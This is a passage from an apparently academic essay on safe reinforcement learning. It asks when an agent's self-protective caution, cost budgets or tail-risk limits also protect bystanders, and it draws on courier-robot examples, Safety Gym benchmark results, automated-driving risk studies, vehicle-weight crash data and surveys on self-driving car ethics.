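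For four of the six methods, the answer depends on a choice that the name of the method doesn't reveal. A safety filter, for example, checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that would break a limit. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write each limit as a function φ_i of the state, and the machine operates safely as long as

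$$\varphi_i(s) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every limit } i.$$

The filter works the same way whether φ is meant to keep a motor from overheating or to keep the machine away from people. After training 880 agents, Hamilton and colleagues concluded that training with such a filter always risks making the agent depend on it. If a firm later removes the filter, outsiders may lose any protection it gave them.

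Whether human intervention protects bystanders depends on what the human wants. García and Fernández describe a robot whose trainer punishes it by pressing a button on a wireless joystick, then takes over and steers it to a better position. A trainer can do this to protect a bystander. But in their general scheme, the teacher shares the agent's goal of maximizing the return or another set criterion. A teacher who shared the courier's goal would send it through the market. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider a means of intervention mandatory in real applications, but not enough by itself to make an agent safe.

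### Four tasks

The two meanings of "safe" are closest in the case of a helicopter that may crash. A crash destroys the machine and can kill people on the ground, so a control program that avoids crashes for the owner's sake also avoids the worst harm to others. García and Fernández infer that the winner of a 2009 helicopter control competition must have crashed rarely, because each crash brought a large negative reward. But a helicopter can endanger another aircraft and still land undamaged. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a drone that has to stay above a lower altitude limit, which prevents collisions with the terrain, and below an upper one, which reflects airspace regulations. Those regulations exist largely for the sake of other aircraft, so a designer who cared only about the drone might leave the upper limit out.

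Risk measures on the return suit a trading agent well, because its investors lose money and the return can record that loss exactly. But the return may omit other people's losses. Suppose a fund has 10 of its owners' capital and 90 of borrowed money, and the owners aren't liable for its debts. If its assets fall by 30, the owners lose 10 and the lenders lose 20. If they fall by 50, the owners still lose 10, but the lenders lose 40. An agent whose return is the owners' profit scores these outcomes the same, however risk-averse it is.

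Hamilton and colleagues point out that an industrial arm may damage itself, other things in the factory or nearby workers. A limit on torque, the turning force at a joint, protects the arm, since Kushwaha and colleagues note that exceeding it even once can cause irreversible hardware damage. The limit may also soften a blow to a worker. But the force that breaks a gearbox can be much greater than the force that breaks a hand, so an arm can stay within its torque limit and still cause a serious injury. A minimum distance from the worker, or a limit on contact force based on what a human body can withstand, directly addresses harm to the worker.

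**A recommender system.** Here, being safe from loss means little more than keeping revenue or engagement steady. Gu and colleagues instead ask that the system not recommend false or racially discriminating information. Someone who believes a false story may click just as often as someone who reads a true one, and the people harmed by a discriminatory story may never use the system. A risk measure on engagement wouldn't reflect either harm. To protect these people, somebody has to label the content or record the harm in another way.

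The two meanings of "safe" therefore agree when an event that harms people also lowers the agent's return enough to make the agent avoid it. They also agree when the designers have included harm to people in what the method limits.

### The case for one broad word

That second possibility is the main defence of using "safe" for both. Rewards, costs, labels and limits can record harm to any party, and an algorithm that keeps a cost below a limit works the same way whether the cost measures scratches on a robot or injuries to workers. A separate theory for each kind of victim would duplicate much of the mathematics. On this view, deciding which harms to count is separate from making the agent act within limits on them, and Kushwaha and colleagues accordingly treat reward specification and alignment as complementary to safe reinforcement learning.

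Designers have sometimes imposed constraints that can protect the people a system affects. García and Fernández mention a tax collection system that Abe and colleagues deployed at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance, with legal, business and resource constraints. The business and resource constraints presumably served the department, but legal limits on collection can protect taxpayers. A reward based on revenue would otherwise count the taxpayers' losses as gains.

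But the defence depends on designers being able to foresee a harm and detect it when it happens. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues warn that simplifying a real problem into a model may discard important factors, and they offer eleven questions for finding the risks in a task. Most concern what might stand in the agent's way or how well it can see and act. Only one is about other actors in the environment and whether the agent should protect them. Amodei and colleagues think side effects are worth tackling in general, not just task by task, since knocking over furniture, for example, is probably bad in a wide variety of tasks.

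Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez make this assumption part of the definition of safe reinforcement learning. Under their definition, an agent whose objectives omit a harm isn't safe, however good its algorithm. This brings the technical term in line with the ordinary meaning of "safe", but no training method can then be called safe by itself, because safety also depends on which harms the designers chose to include.

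Designers must also decide how much weight to give each party's harm. Gu and colleagues treat how to balance one party's safety against another's as an open question, and illustrate it with the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley saves five people and kills one. If a single cost adds up damage to the arm and injury to the worker, the agent can reduce damage to the arm by allowing more injury to the worker and still stay within the cost limit.

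Even designers who can foresee, detect and weigh a harm need a reason to include it in the reward. The courier firm decides whether to count the bystander's injury, but counting it would lower the firm's average return, while the benefit would go to bystanders.

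## When does an agent's self-protection protect others, and when does it endanger them?

If the firm never counts the bystander's injury, people in the market may still benefit from the robot's caution, but only if the robot's losses tend to happen when they are harmed. This is true in some tasks, but in others its caution makes no difference to anyone else or puts them in more danger.

### Shared loss, independence and transfer

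A loss is shared when the same event hurts both the agent and somebody else. Suppose the courier robot is now fragile, so a collision in the market wrecks it as well as doing 100 units of harm to a bystander. The market route is quicker and returns 11 with probability 0.95 and 0 with probability 0.05, while the detour returns a sure 10. A risk-neutral robot goes through the market, because its expected return there is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which is more than 10. Under CVaR at 5%, the market scores 0 and the detour 10, so the robot takes the detour. The firm gives up 0.45 per delivery on average, and bystanders avoid an expected harm of 5.

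The robot avoids the market only because of the damage to itself, so mild caution may not be enough to keep it away. With exponential utility at β = 0.1, the market scores about 10.05 in units of return, and the robot still goes there. It takes the detour at β = 0.2, where the market's score drops to about 9.31. A bumper that let the robot finish its delivery after a collision would also remove the bystander's protection. The market would then return 11 every time, and the robot would go there under every measure, even if the bumper didn't soften the impact on the bystander.

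Independence means that the agent can reduce its own risk without changing anyone else's. Suppose every delivery goes through the market, collisions don't affect the robot's return, and it chooses only between two batteries. With the cheap battery, the return is usually 11, but in one delivery in twenty the battery dies after the robot has left the market, and the return is 0. With the better battery, the return is always 10. A cautious robot chooses the better battery, but it injures as many people as it would with the cheap one.

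In a transfer, the agent lowers its own risk by raising someone else's. The toll example was a transfer, because caution led the robot to choose the market over the harmless detour.

| Case | Risk-neutral choice | Choice under CVaR at 5% | Chance of injury per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Market, mean 10.45 | Detour, sure 10 | Falls from 5% to 0 |
| Independence | Cheap battery, mean 10.45 | Better battery, sure 10 | Stays at 5% |
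| Transfer | Detour, mean 9.5 | Market, sure 9 | Rises from 0 to 5% |

To tell these cases apart, a designer has to compare the options with each other. On the toll version of the market route, for example, the return is always 9, so it has no statistical connection with injuries. The transfer appears only when we compare that route with the detour.

A self-driving car can transfer risk by moving sideways in its lane. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent under which a car could move away from a truck for its own safety, even if this brought it closer to a small car on the other side. The patent also allows for keeping more distance from vulnerable road users, so the same steering could protect either the car itself or others.

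### A vehicle that counts other people's risk

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues measured what happens to other road users when a simulated vehicle minimizes only its own risk. They argue that earlier planners, including one that Geisslinger and colleagues designed around ethical principles, either consider risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective or assume it is the same for everyone.

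Both parties want to avoid a collision, but their risks can differ in severity and uncertainty. A crash between a car and a bicycle is usually far worse for the cyclist. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have a clear view of that driver, who has no warning before the car cuts in.

Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as the expected severity of a collision: the severity of each possible collision, weighted by its probability. They write R^{e←o} for the risk to the automated vehicle e from a collision with road user o, and R^{o←e} for the risk to that road user from the same vehicle. At each time step k, the vehicle predicts the next N_P steps and adds up these risks over the N other road users in one of three ways:

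$$J_{\text{egoistic}} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{n=k}^{k+N_P}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\gamma(n-k)\,R_n^{e\leftarrow o}$$

$$J_{\text{altruistic}} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{n=k}^{k+N_P}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\gamma(n-k)\,R_n^{o\leftarrow e}$$

$$J_{\text{collective}} = \frac{J_{\text{egoistic}} + J_{\text{altruistic}}}{2}$$

Here γ weights each predicted step by how far ahead it is, and w sets the importance of risk relative to the vehicle's other aims. If every collision were equally severe and equally uncertain for both parties, the three costs would be the same, so it wouldn't matter which one the vehicle minimized.

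The vehicle looks for the sequence of steering and speed commands that minimizes the chosen risk cost plus penalties for deviating from its reference path or speed, straying from its lane and moving abruptly. It carries out the first command, then plans again from its new position. This method, called model predictive control, uses a traffic model that the designers supply, so the vehicle doesn't learn its behaviour from rewards.

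The 683 scenarios came from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving situations. They were 547 hand-crafted T-junctions, 71 hand-crafted merges and 65 scenes recorded on a US highway. The vehicle needed an estimate of how well other road users could predict its movements, so Tolksdorf and colleagues ran the collective and altruistic costs with low, moderate and high uncertainty. The egoistic cost ignores this uncertainty and needed only one run, for a total of seven simulations per scenario.

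In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic vehicle turned left before another car entered the junction, while the collective and altruistic vehicles stopped to let a car pass. In a merging scenario, the collective vehicle accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict it well. When they couldn't, it slowed and merged into a larger gap further back.

Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost reduced the average risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Switching from the collective to the egoistic cost would therefore cut the vehicle's own risk by about 7% to 8% and raise the risk to each other road user by about 9% to 29%.

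Basic calculus helps explain why such favourable trades are available. Suppose a plan minimizes the vehicle's own total cost, the costs are smooth, and no limit on steering or speed constrains the plan. Because the cost is almost flat near its minimum, a small change of size ε raises it only in proportion to ε², but can lower other people's risk in proportion to ε. The first small concession to others therefore adds almost nothing to the vehicle's cost, though larger ones, like those in the simulations, raise it noticeably.

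The collective vehicle lost little progress. At the T-junctions it travelled 51.7 to 52.0 metres on average, against 52.3 for the egoistic vehicle. In the merging scenarios it travelled further than the egoistic vehicle at low and moderate uncertainty but less far at high uncertainty.

Total risk, counting both the vehicle's and other people's, was highest under the altruistic cost function. Like the egoistic cost function, it omits one party's harm, in this case harm to the vehicle and any passengers. At the T-junctions, other people's risk was lowest with the altruistic vehicle, but across all the scenarios it didn't consistently reduce that risk much more than the collective vehicle did.

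These percentages describe expected severity rather than tail risk, so a one-in-ten chance of a collision with severity 1 counts the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of one with severity 100. The experiment changed whose losses the vehicle counted but not how it weighted rare disasters. In the supplementary results, total risk varied less between scenarios under the collective cost than under the egoistic one in only four of the nine combinations of scenario type and uncertainty. The collective cost's advantage on average therefore doesn't imply more consistent outcomes.

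The other vehicles in the simulations never react. A real driver might brake when the automated car turned across the junction, which would lower the risk, or swerve towards a third vehicle, which would create a risk that the model leaves out. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that predict a vehicle's movements from another driver's position are still early in development. They gave every road user in a scenario the same level of uncertainty, although a driver with the car in a blind spot would know much less than one facing it. The reported risks are the planner's own estimates, so the percentages don't measure reductions in actual crashes or injuries.

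### Heavier cars

Car buyers face a similar choice when they decide how heavy a car to buy. In a head-on collision where two cars lock together, momentum determines how the change in speed divides between them. For masses m₁ and m₂ and closing speed v,

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v, \qquad \Delta v_2 = \frac{m_1}{m_1+m_2}\,v.$$

The two cars' changes in speed always add up to v, their closing speed. If two 3,000-pound cars collide at a closing speed of 60 miles per hour, each changes speed by 30. If one weighs 4,000 pounds instead, its change falls to about 26 and the other car's rises to about 34.

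Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, estimated the effect on deaths from police-reported crashes in eight US states. Their data on two-vehicle collisions cover 4.8 million vehicles with known weights, about 2.8 million of them with all the details that the preferred analysis needed. They modelled the probability of a death in one vehicle as

$$P(\text{death}) = \beta_1 \times \text{other vehicle's weight} + \beta_2 \times \text{own weight} + \text{controls},$$

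where the controls include such things as seat belt use, the drivers' ages, the time and the place. In their preferred version, an extra 1,000 pounds on the other vehicle raised the probability by 0.11 percentage points, or 47% of the average. The published version, *Pounds That Kill* (2013), gives a range of 40% to 50% from three methods of estimation.

In a slightly simpler version of the model, an extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight lowered the risk of death inside that vehicle by 0.10 percentage points and raised the risk in the other vehicle by about the same amount. Once a collision happens, then, extra weight appears to shift the risk of death almost entirely from one vehicle to the other. But the estimate of the protective effect is less reliable than the estimate of the danger to others, because it doubled when Anderson and Auffhammer controlled for drivers' characteristics, mainly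 age. Older people seem to drive heavier cars and are more likely to die in a crash. For serious injuries, extra weight protected a vehicle's own occupants somewhat more than it endangered those in the other vehicle.

Anderson and Auffhammer's tests suggest that the effect does not arise because people who buy heavy cars drive in ways that make crashes more severe. In collisions between vehicles of equal weight, heavier pairs were no deadlier. The effect also persisted when they compared vehicles of the same make and model, and when they used differences in weight that came from the number of people on board. Their estimates assume that a collision has already occurred. Heavier vehicles take longer to stop and may crash more often, so the full danger to others could be greater.

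If the law made the heavy car's driver pay for deaths in the other car, the driver would share the loss instead of transferring it. Anderson and Auffhammer explain that the law mostly didn't do this, because drivers are liable only if they were negligent, and few could pay anything near the $5.8 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a life. Forty-four states set the minimum insurance cover at $25,000 or less for each person injured.

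The amount of danger people impose on others to gain a given amount of safety varies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers founded, analysed crashes from 2017 to 2022 between vehicles up to four years old. According to IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers* (2025), each extra 500 pounds on a car below the average weight of 4,000 pounds was associated with 17 fewer deaths among its own drivers per million vehicles registered for a year, and at most one more death in the cars it hit. For pickups above that weight, it was associated with at most one fewer death inside and seven more in the cars they hit. A buyer who adds weight to a heavy pickup therefore endangers others while gaining almost no protection.

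Monfort's *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, the study behind these figures, measures "self-protection" and "aggressivity" separately. A vehicle's aggressivity can fall without a loss of self-protection. The heaviest SUVs used to kill the drivers of the cars they hit at 1.9 times the rate that cars did. That ratio fell to 1.2 after manufacturers made several changes, including lowering the impact structures of SUVs to line up with those of cars.

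Each buyer's heavier car endangers other drivers, which gives them a reason to buy heavier cars too. US crash tests simulate a collision between vehicles of equal weight, so safety ratings leave out the advantage of being heavier. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) uses sales and crash data from Texas to calculate what would happen if the ratings included it. Buyers would respond to a 100-pound increase in the average car by choosing cars about 7 pounds heavier, and the new ratings would immediately impose up to $215 million in costs from deaths on other people. A more accurate measure of the buyer's own risk would thus make things worse for everyone else. These figures come from a model of a rating that doesn't exist, so they are less certain than the crash estimates.

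The car data are only an analogy for a trained agent. The physics carries over, because the extra force on a lighter car would be the same if software were driving the heavy one. But a buyer chooses a car's weight once, knowing something about crashes, while a trained agent learns many small actions from the rewards it has received. The data show that transfers of risk can be large and that self-protection can encourage them, but not how often a learning agent would discover actions that transfer risk.

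### What people want from a self-driving car

Designers choose a car's reward, so the public's preferences could decide whether it includes other people's risk. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents from 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, participants rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers whatever happened to pedestrians. It was 19 for a car that minimized deaths, when participants imagined that it would sacrifice them and a family member.

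People said they were less likely to buy a self-driving car if regulation required it to minimize deaths. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying one was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that the rule could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of a safer technology. A manufacturer that followed buyers' stated preferences would leave pedestrians' deaths out of the car's objective, or give them little weight, even though its customers thought this less moral.

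These scenarios all involved certain deaths, as Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge, whereas ordinary driving involves small risks. Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles. Any crash would kill everyone involved. The overall chance of a crash was lowest in the middle, but moving closer to one vehicle reduced the danger to the other.

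On average, participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the car, accepting some extra risk to protect a larger group. The shift was modest, at about six and a half of the slider's 99 steps on the fitted line for imagined passengers, when the split changed from one person on each side to five on one side and one on the other. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92% correctly answered that the middle was safest for the car, which makes a misunderstanding unlikely.

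Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, report similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Most participants did not simply minimize the probability of an accident.

The German study asked people where a car should drive, while Bonnefon and colleagues also asked which car they would buy, so the study doesn't directly contradict the earlier surveys. Other experiments suggest that answers depend on how researchers present the choice. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that the preferred action depended strongly on whether participants took the position of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, found that most participants programmed their car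 to save five pedestrians rather than the driver, but the perceived risk of injury affected this choice.

People in these studies gave some weight to strangers without anyone paying them to, so the surveys are better evidence about the designers and their customers than about a trained agent. The designers can't tell from the return alone whether caution has protected other people or endangered them. They would have to record injuries and compare the number under the cautious policy with the number under a risk-neutral one.

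## Does recording harm as a separate cost close the gap?

Besides using its injury record to compare policies afterwards, a firm can give the record to the robot as a second number, separate from the reward, and limit how large that number may get. The bystander's injury then affects the choice of route even though the market route still returns 10 every time, and nobody has to decide in advance how many late deliveries an injury is worth. The firm must still choose the limit, and only recorded injuries count towards it.

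### Reward, cost and budget

The standard model is the constrained MDP. At each step the agent receives a reward and a cost, which is zero or more. The costs of an episode add up to the recorded cost C, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d,$$

where d is the cost budget.

Suppose cameras in the market report every injury to the courier firm, which records 100 units of cost for each. The market route still returns 10 but has an expected cost of 5. The detour returns 9.5 on average and has a cost of 0. With a cost budget of 0, the robot always takes the detour, and with a budget of 5 or more it always takes the market. With a budget of 1, the best policy randomly picks the market on one delivery in five. Its average return is 9.6 and its expected cost is exactly 1.

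Many algorithms find such a policy by turning the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$$

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, treating each unit of cost as a loss of λ units of reward. The algorithm then measures the average cost C̄ of recent episodes and updates the multiplier with a small step size η:

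$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar C - d)\big)$$

The courier prefers the market when 10 − 5λ is more than 9.5, that is, when λ is below 0.1. Suppose the budget is 1, the step size is 0.01 and the multiplier λ starts at zero. The courier goes through the market and exceeds the budget by 4 each round, so λ rises by 0.04 a round and reaches 0.12 after three rounds. The courier then switches to the detour and stays under the budget by 1 each round, so λ falls by 0.01 a round until the courier prefers the market again. Over many rounds, it takes the market once for every four times it takes the detour, which uses exactly the budget on average. The multiplier stays near 0.1, which is the shadow price of the budget, meaning the extra return that one more unit of budget would bring.

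The procedure is less dependable with neural networks. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that it doesn't guarantee the final policy stays within even the average limit. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, found that two widely used versions kept oscillating unless the multiplier changed very slowly or the cost limit was very low.

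### What the benchmarks record as cost

Researchers often test constrained agents in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, or in its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a small robot moves among randomly placed obstacles and has 1,000 steps to reach goals, press buttons or push a box as many times as it can. Safety-Gymnasium also has locomotion tasks, where a simulated body such as the two-legged HalfCheetah earns reward for running but has a speed limit.

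The simulators don't specify who or what each recorded event would hurt, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Recorded event | Type of task | What it would most plausibly hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a hazard zone | Navigation | The robot |
| Hitting a pillar | Navigation | Mainly the robot |
| Touching a vase | Navigation | The vase, and so its owner |
| Hitting a "gremlin", a moving object | Navigation | The moving object and the robot |
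| Pressing the wrong button | Navigation | Unclear, since it depends on what the button does |
| Exceeding the speed limit | Locomotion | Nobody directly, though speed can endanger the robot or anyone nearby |

Only the vase and the gremlin clearly stand for something other than the robot, and none of the six events involves a person. The cost signal doesn't distinguish events involving these two from the others. Markowitz and colleagues used Safety Gym's default setting, which records a cost of 1 for any step with at least one event. Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks add the costs of simultaneous events, but the total still doesn't reflect severity. A robot that sits in a hazard zone for 25 steps has the same cost as one that hits a gremlin on 25 separate steps.

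Other simulators come closer to measuring harm to outsiders. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) also tests its agent in a driving simulator that records a cost when the agent hits another vehicle or an obstacle, or leaves the road. McCarthy and colleagues used a simulated building in which the reward reflects demand on the electricity grid and the cost records temperatures outside a comfort band. The people inside the building would bear most of that harm.

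A simulator can detect every contact because it calculates the position of every object. Outside a simulator, an injury adds to C only if a sensor or a person detects it, somebody records it, and the record attributes it to the robot. If a cyclist swerves to avoid the courier and falls, a contact sensor registers nothing. The firm may never learn of a bruise that appears the next day.

Partial detection can remove the protection completely. If the market's cameras detect only one injury in five, the recorded cost averages 1 while the real harm averages 5. A robot with a budget of 1 can then go through the market on every delivery and stay within its limit.

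### Pessimistic training with a price on each collision

An early experiment by Markowitz and colleagues seems at first to show that risk aversion about the return protects the surroundings without any constraint. They trained the Point and Car robots on three Safety Gym tasks each, using the versions with the most obstacles, and repeated every training run with five random seeds.

Their method sorts each batch of 30 or so episodes by total reward and gives the bad ones more influence on the next policy update. The weights come from the function

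$$w(p) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \eta\big),$$

where p is an episode's rank as a fraction of the batch, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and η here sets the degree of pessimism. An episode's influence is proportional to the slope of w at its rank. At η = 0.5, their main setting, an episode at the 5th percentile has about five times the influence of one at the 95th.

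In five of the six tasks, the pessimistic agents had fewer adverse events and a higher total reward than agents trained with two standard methods, PPO and TRPO. In the sixth, agents with a milder setting, η = 0.25, did the same. In the task where the Car robot presses buttons, for example, average total reward in tests rose from 11.5 to 16.7.

But the agents had a direct reason to avoid the events. Safety Gym logs adverse events without putting them in the reward, so for these runs Markowitz and colleagues subtracted 0.025 from the reward for each event in the pushing tasks, 0.05 in the button tasks and 0.075 in the goal tasks. A hundred events in a goal task would therefore lower the return by 7.5, and the ordinary Point agent averaged only 15.6 on that task. Because collisions lowered an episode's return, an agent that concentrated on its worst episodes also concentrated on collisions.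 The results are therefore evidence only about harm that the reward penalizes.

No run in the paper or its appendix combines pessimistic weighting with adverse events left out of the objective. The line marked "zero penalty" on some of the graphs shows the cost reached by standard PPO and TRPO agents trained without regard to cost. In the constrained runs, where pessimistic agents earned more reward than their rivals at the same cost, the events entered the objective through a learned multiplier. The missing experiment would be easy to run by keeping η at 0.5, fixing the multiplier at zero and counting the logged events. Pessimism might still reduce collisions with pillars, because they block the robot and slow it down, but it would give the robot no such reason to avoid a hazard zone that it could cross without losing reward.

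Markowitz and colleagues also think that pessimism helped the agents explore. Ordinary training gradually makes an agent's actions less random. Emphasizing bad episodes mostly pushes the agent away from poor actions rather than towards one good one, so its behaviour stays more varied and it is less likely to settle early on a mediocre policy. The test results support this, because in the three tasks with detailed figures, the pessimistic agents had a higher average reward than agents trained to maximize the average, so the latter can't have found their best policy. Some of the fall in collisions may therefore come from better learning rather than a preference for safer outcomes. Exploration can't be the whole explanation, though, because a rival method with even more random behaviour did worse.

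### What a limit on average cost allows

When the courier has a budget of 1, it goes through the market on one delivery in five and injures somebody on one delivery in a hundred. The average cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the robot complies. The worst 5% of deliveries consist of the 1% with an injury and another 4% without one, so the CVaR of the cost at 5% is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 100 + 0.04 \times 0}{0.05} = 20.$$

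A larger harm makes no difference to compliance if it is proportionately rarer. One chance in 10,000 of 10,000 units also averages 1.

Keswani and colleagues show that if costs are never negative and their true average is at most β, the CVaR at level ε can reach β/ε but not exceed it, because the worst cases can account for at most the entire average. With β = 1 and ε = 0.05 the bound is 20, so the courier's tail is as bad as an average limit of 1 allows. The multiplier can't correct this because its update uses only the average, so two policies with the same average cost get the same penalty however differently their costs are spread.

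McCarthy and colleagues tested this in a small maze with a cost limit of 5. The long path to the goal always has a cost of 4. The short path earns more reward, and its cost is usually 2 but rises to 20 if a guard is present. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path's average cost is 4.7, just within the limit. With a 10% chance, it is 3.8, less than the long path's. Agents with a limit on average cost never settled on the long path at either setting, in ten training runs each.

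### Limits on the tail of the cost

The natural correction is to apply the limit to the bad tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$$

With α = 0.05 and d = 1, the courier may go through the market on only one delivery in a hundred, which cuts the chance of an injury to 1 in 2,000. A limit of 0.05 on the average cost would have the same effect, because every injury costs the same and injuries are rare. When costs differ in size, a tail limit can rule out a rare, large harm while allowing a certain, small one with the same average cost, which a limit on the average can't do. Suppose another route always does 1 unit of damage by scuffing a garden wall. A limit of 1 on the average allows both this route and a 1% chance of 100 units, while a limit of 1 on the CVaR allows only the scuffing.

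To train under a tail limit, an algorithm typically uses distributional reinforcement learning to predict the distribution of future costs instead of returns, and penalizes actions by the average of the worst part of that distribution (the CVaR). Keswani and colleagues update the multiplier on this penalty using the CVaR of costs in recent episodes rather than the mean. They use the costs that actually occurred, so the penalty still rises if the learned distribution underestimates the tail.

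In the maze, an earlier tail-limited method found the long path in 60% of runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in 30% when it was 10%. In other runs, it explored so cautiously that it got stuck and took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues' method explores more optimistically, favouring actions that might be better than currently estimated. It found the long path in 100% of runs with the 15% chance and 80% with the 10% chance.

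They also trained agents on a shortened version of PointGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, with a cost limit of 10. The agent trained with a limit on average cost averaged 15.5 overall and 31.0 in its worst quarter of episodes. With a limit on the worst quarter, their method brought these down to 3.9 and 10.0, while the reward fell only from 35.1 to 32.8. The tail limit doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the first agent had failed to meet even its own limit on the average. In the simulated building, protecting the occupants reduced the reward more, from about −606 to −1,299, while the average cost in the worst 5% of episodes fell from 861 to 703, below the limit of 720.

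Keswani and colleagues report that their method had the lowest cost of those they compared in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. But their main results are average costs, which don't show how bad the worst episodes were.

A designer can instead limit the probability that cost exceeds a threshold, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) do in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. If a policy's CVaR at level ε is within the threshold, its cost exceeds that threshold with probability at most ε, but the reverse doesn't hold. Once two injuries are over the threshold, a limit on probability makes no distinction between one of 100 units and one of 10,000, whereas CVaR rises with the size of the harm.

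Tangri and Calliess argue that estimates of CVaR become unstable when the tail is very small, because they depend on only a few episodes. If the courier injures someone on 1% of deliveries, a batch of 30 deliveries contains no injury about 74% of the time. In such a batch, the recorded tail is zero and the multiplier falls.

Their alternative uses every episode in the batch. Cantelli's inequality gives the highest possible probability of exceeding a threshold ℓ for any distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and it leads to the condition

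$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)\,\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2, \qquad \mu \le \ell.$$

This is cautious because it guards against the worst distribution with that mean and variance. With a threshold of 50 and ε = 0.05, an exact limit would let the courier use the market on every trip, since injuries occur on exactly 5% of them. The Cantelli condition allows the market on only about a quarter of trips. Tangri and Calliess report that their method was the only one that reliably stayed within the probability limit in all three test environments. The method still needs injuries in its data, because a batch without any has a mean and variance of zero.

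### When an agent can control the tail

In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming published the broadest check so far among these studies. They evaluated each trained agent over 100 episodes and called a policy "tail-safe" if the average cost of its worst ten episodes was within the budget of 25.

On three navigation tasks, five standard methods that limit average cost all produced policies whose average cost in the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average. The exception was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) on PointGoal1, whose cost averaged 19 overall but 139 in the worst 10% of episodes.

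Stricter limits didn't help. Across 38 training runs on two navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including a tail-driven multiplier and a learned distribution of costs for each state and action. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped earning reward, but the tail of the costs stayed far above the budget. Tetteh and Fleming then tested OQ-SAC, an adaptation of McCarthy and colleagues' method, on four navigation and four locomotion tasks.

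| Task | Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost in worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | SAC with an average limit | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant (locomotion) | SAC with an average limit | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe with every seed on three of the four locomotion tasks and with four of five seeds on the fourth. No method was tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks. The locomotion results didn't depend on modelling the tail, since a version of OQ-SAC that penalized average cost was also tail-safe on both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. Some standard agents were also tail-safe in single-seed tests when trained with a limit on average cost of 5 or 10 instead of 25.

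Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were within the budget and most earned a high return. On PointButton1, only 7% were within the budget. The courier's detour is both safe and rewarding, because nobody gets hurt and 95% of deliveries arrive on time. If every route except the market made the parcel late, a strict limit would leave the robot with almost no return.

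Keeping most episodes safe isn't enough if the rest are very bad. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within the cost budget, but the worst 10% had an average cost of 116, and the robot earned no reward.

The agents controlled the tail where the cost recorded their own speed, but not where it recorded what they ran into. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect outsiders by recording harm as a separate cost. However, Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their data can't separate the type of task from the way costs are distributed, and most of their results rest on three seeds. McCarthy and colleagues' success on PointGoal1 also suggests that the failure may not be final. Their budget allowed the same cost per step, but they trained for five million steps instead of one million, altered the simulation to speed up learning, and limited the worst quarter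 of episodes rather than the worst tenth.

### Harm outside the cost signal

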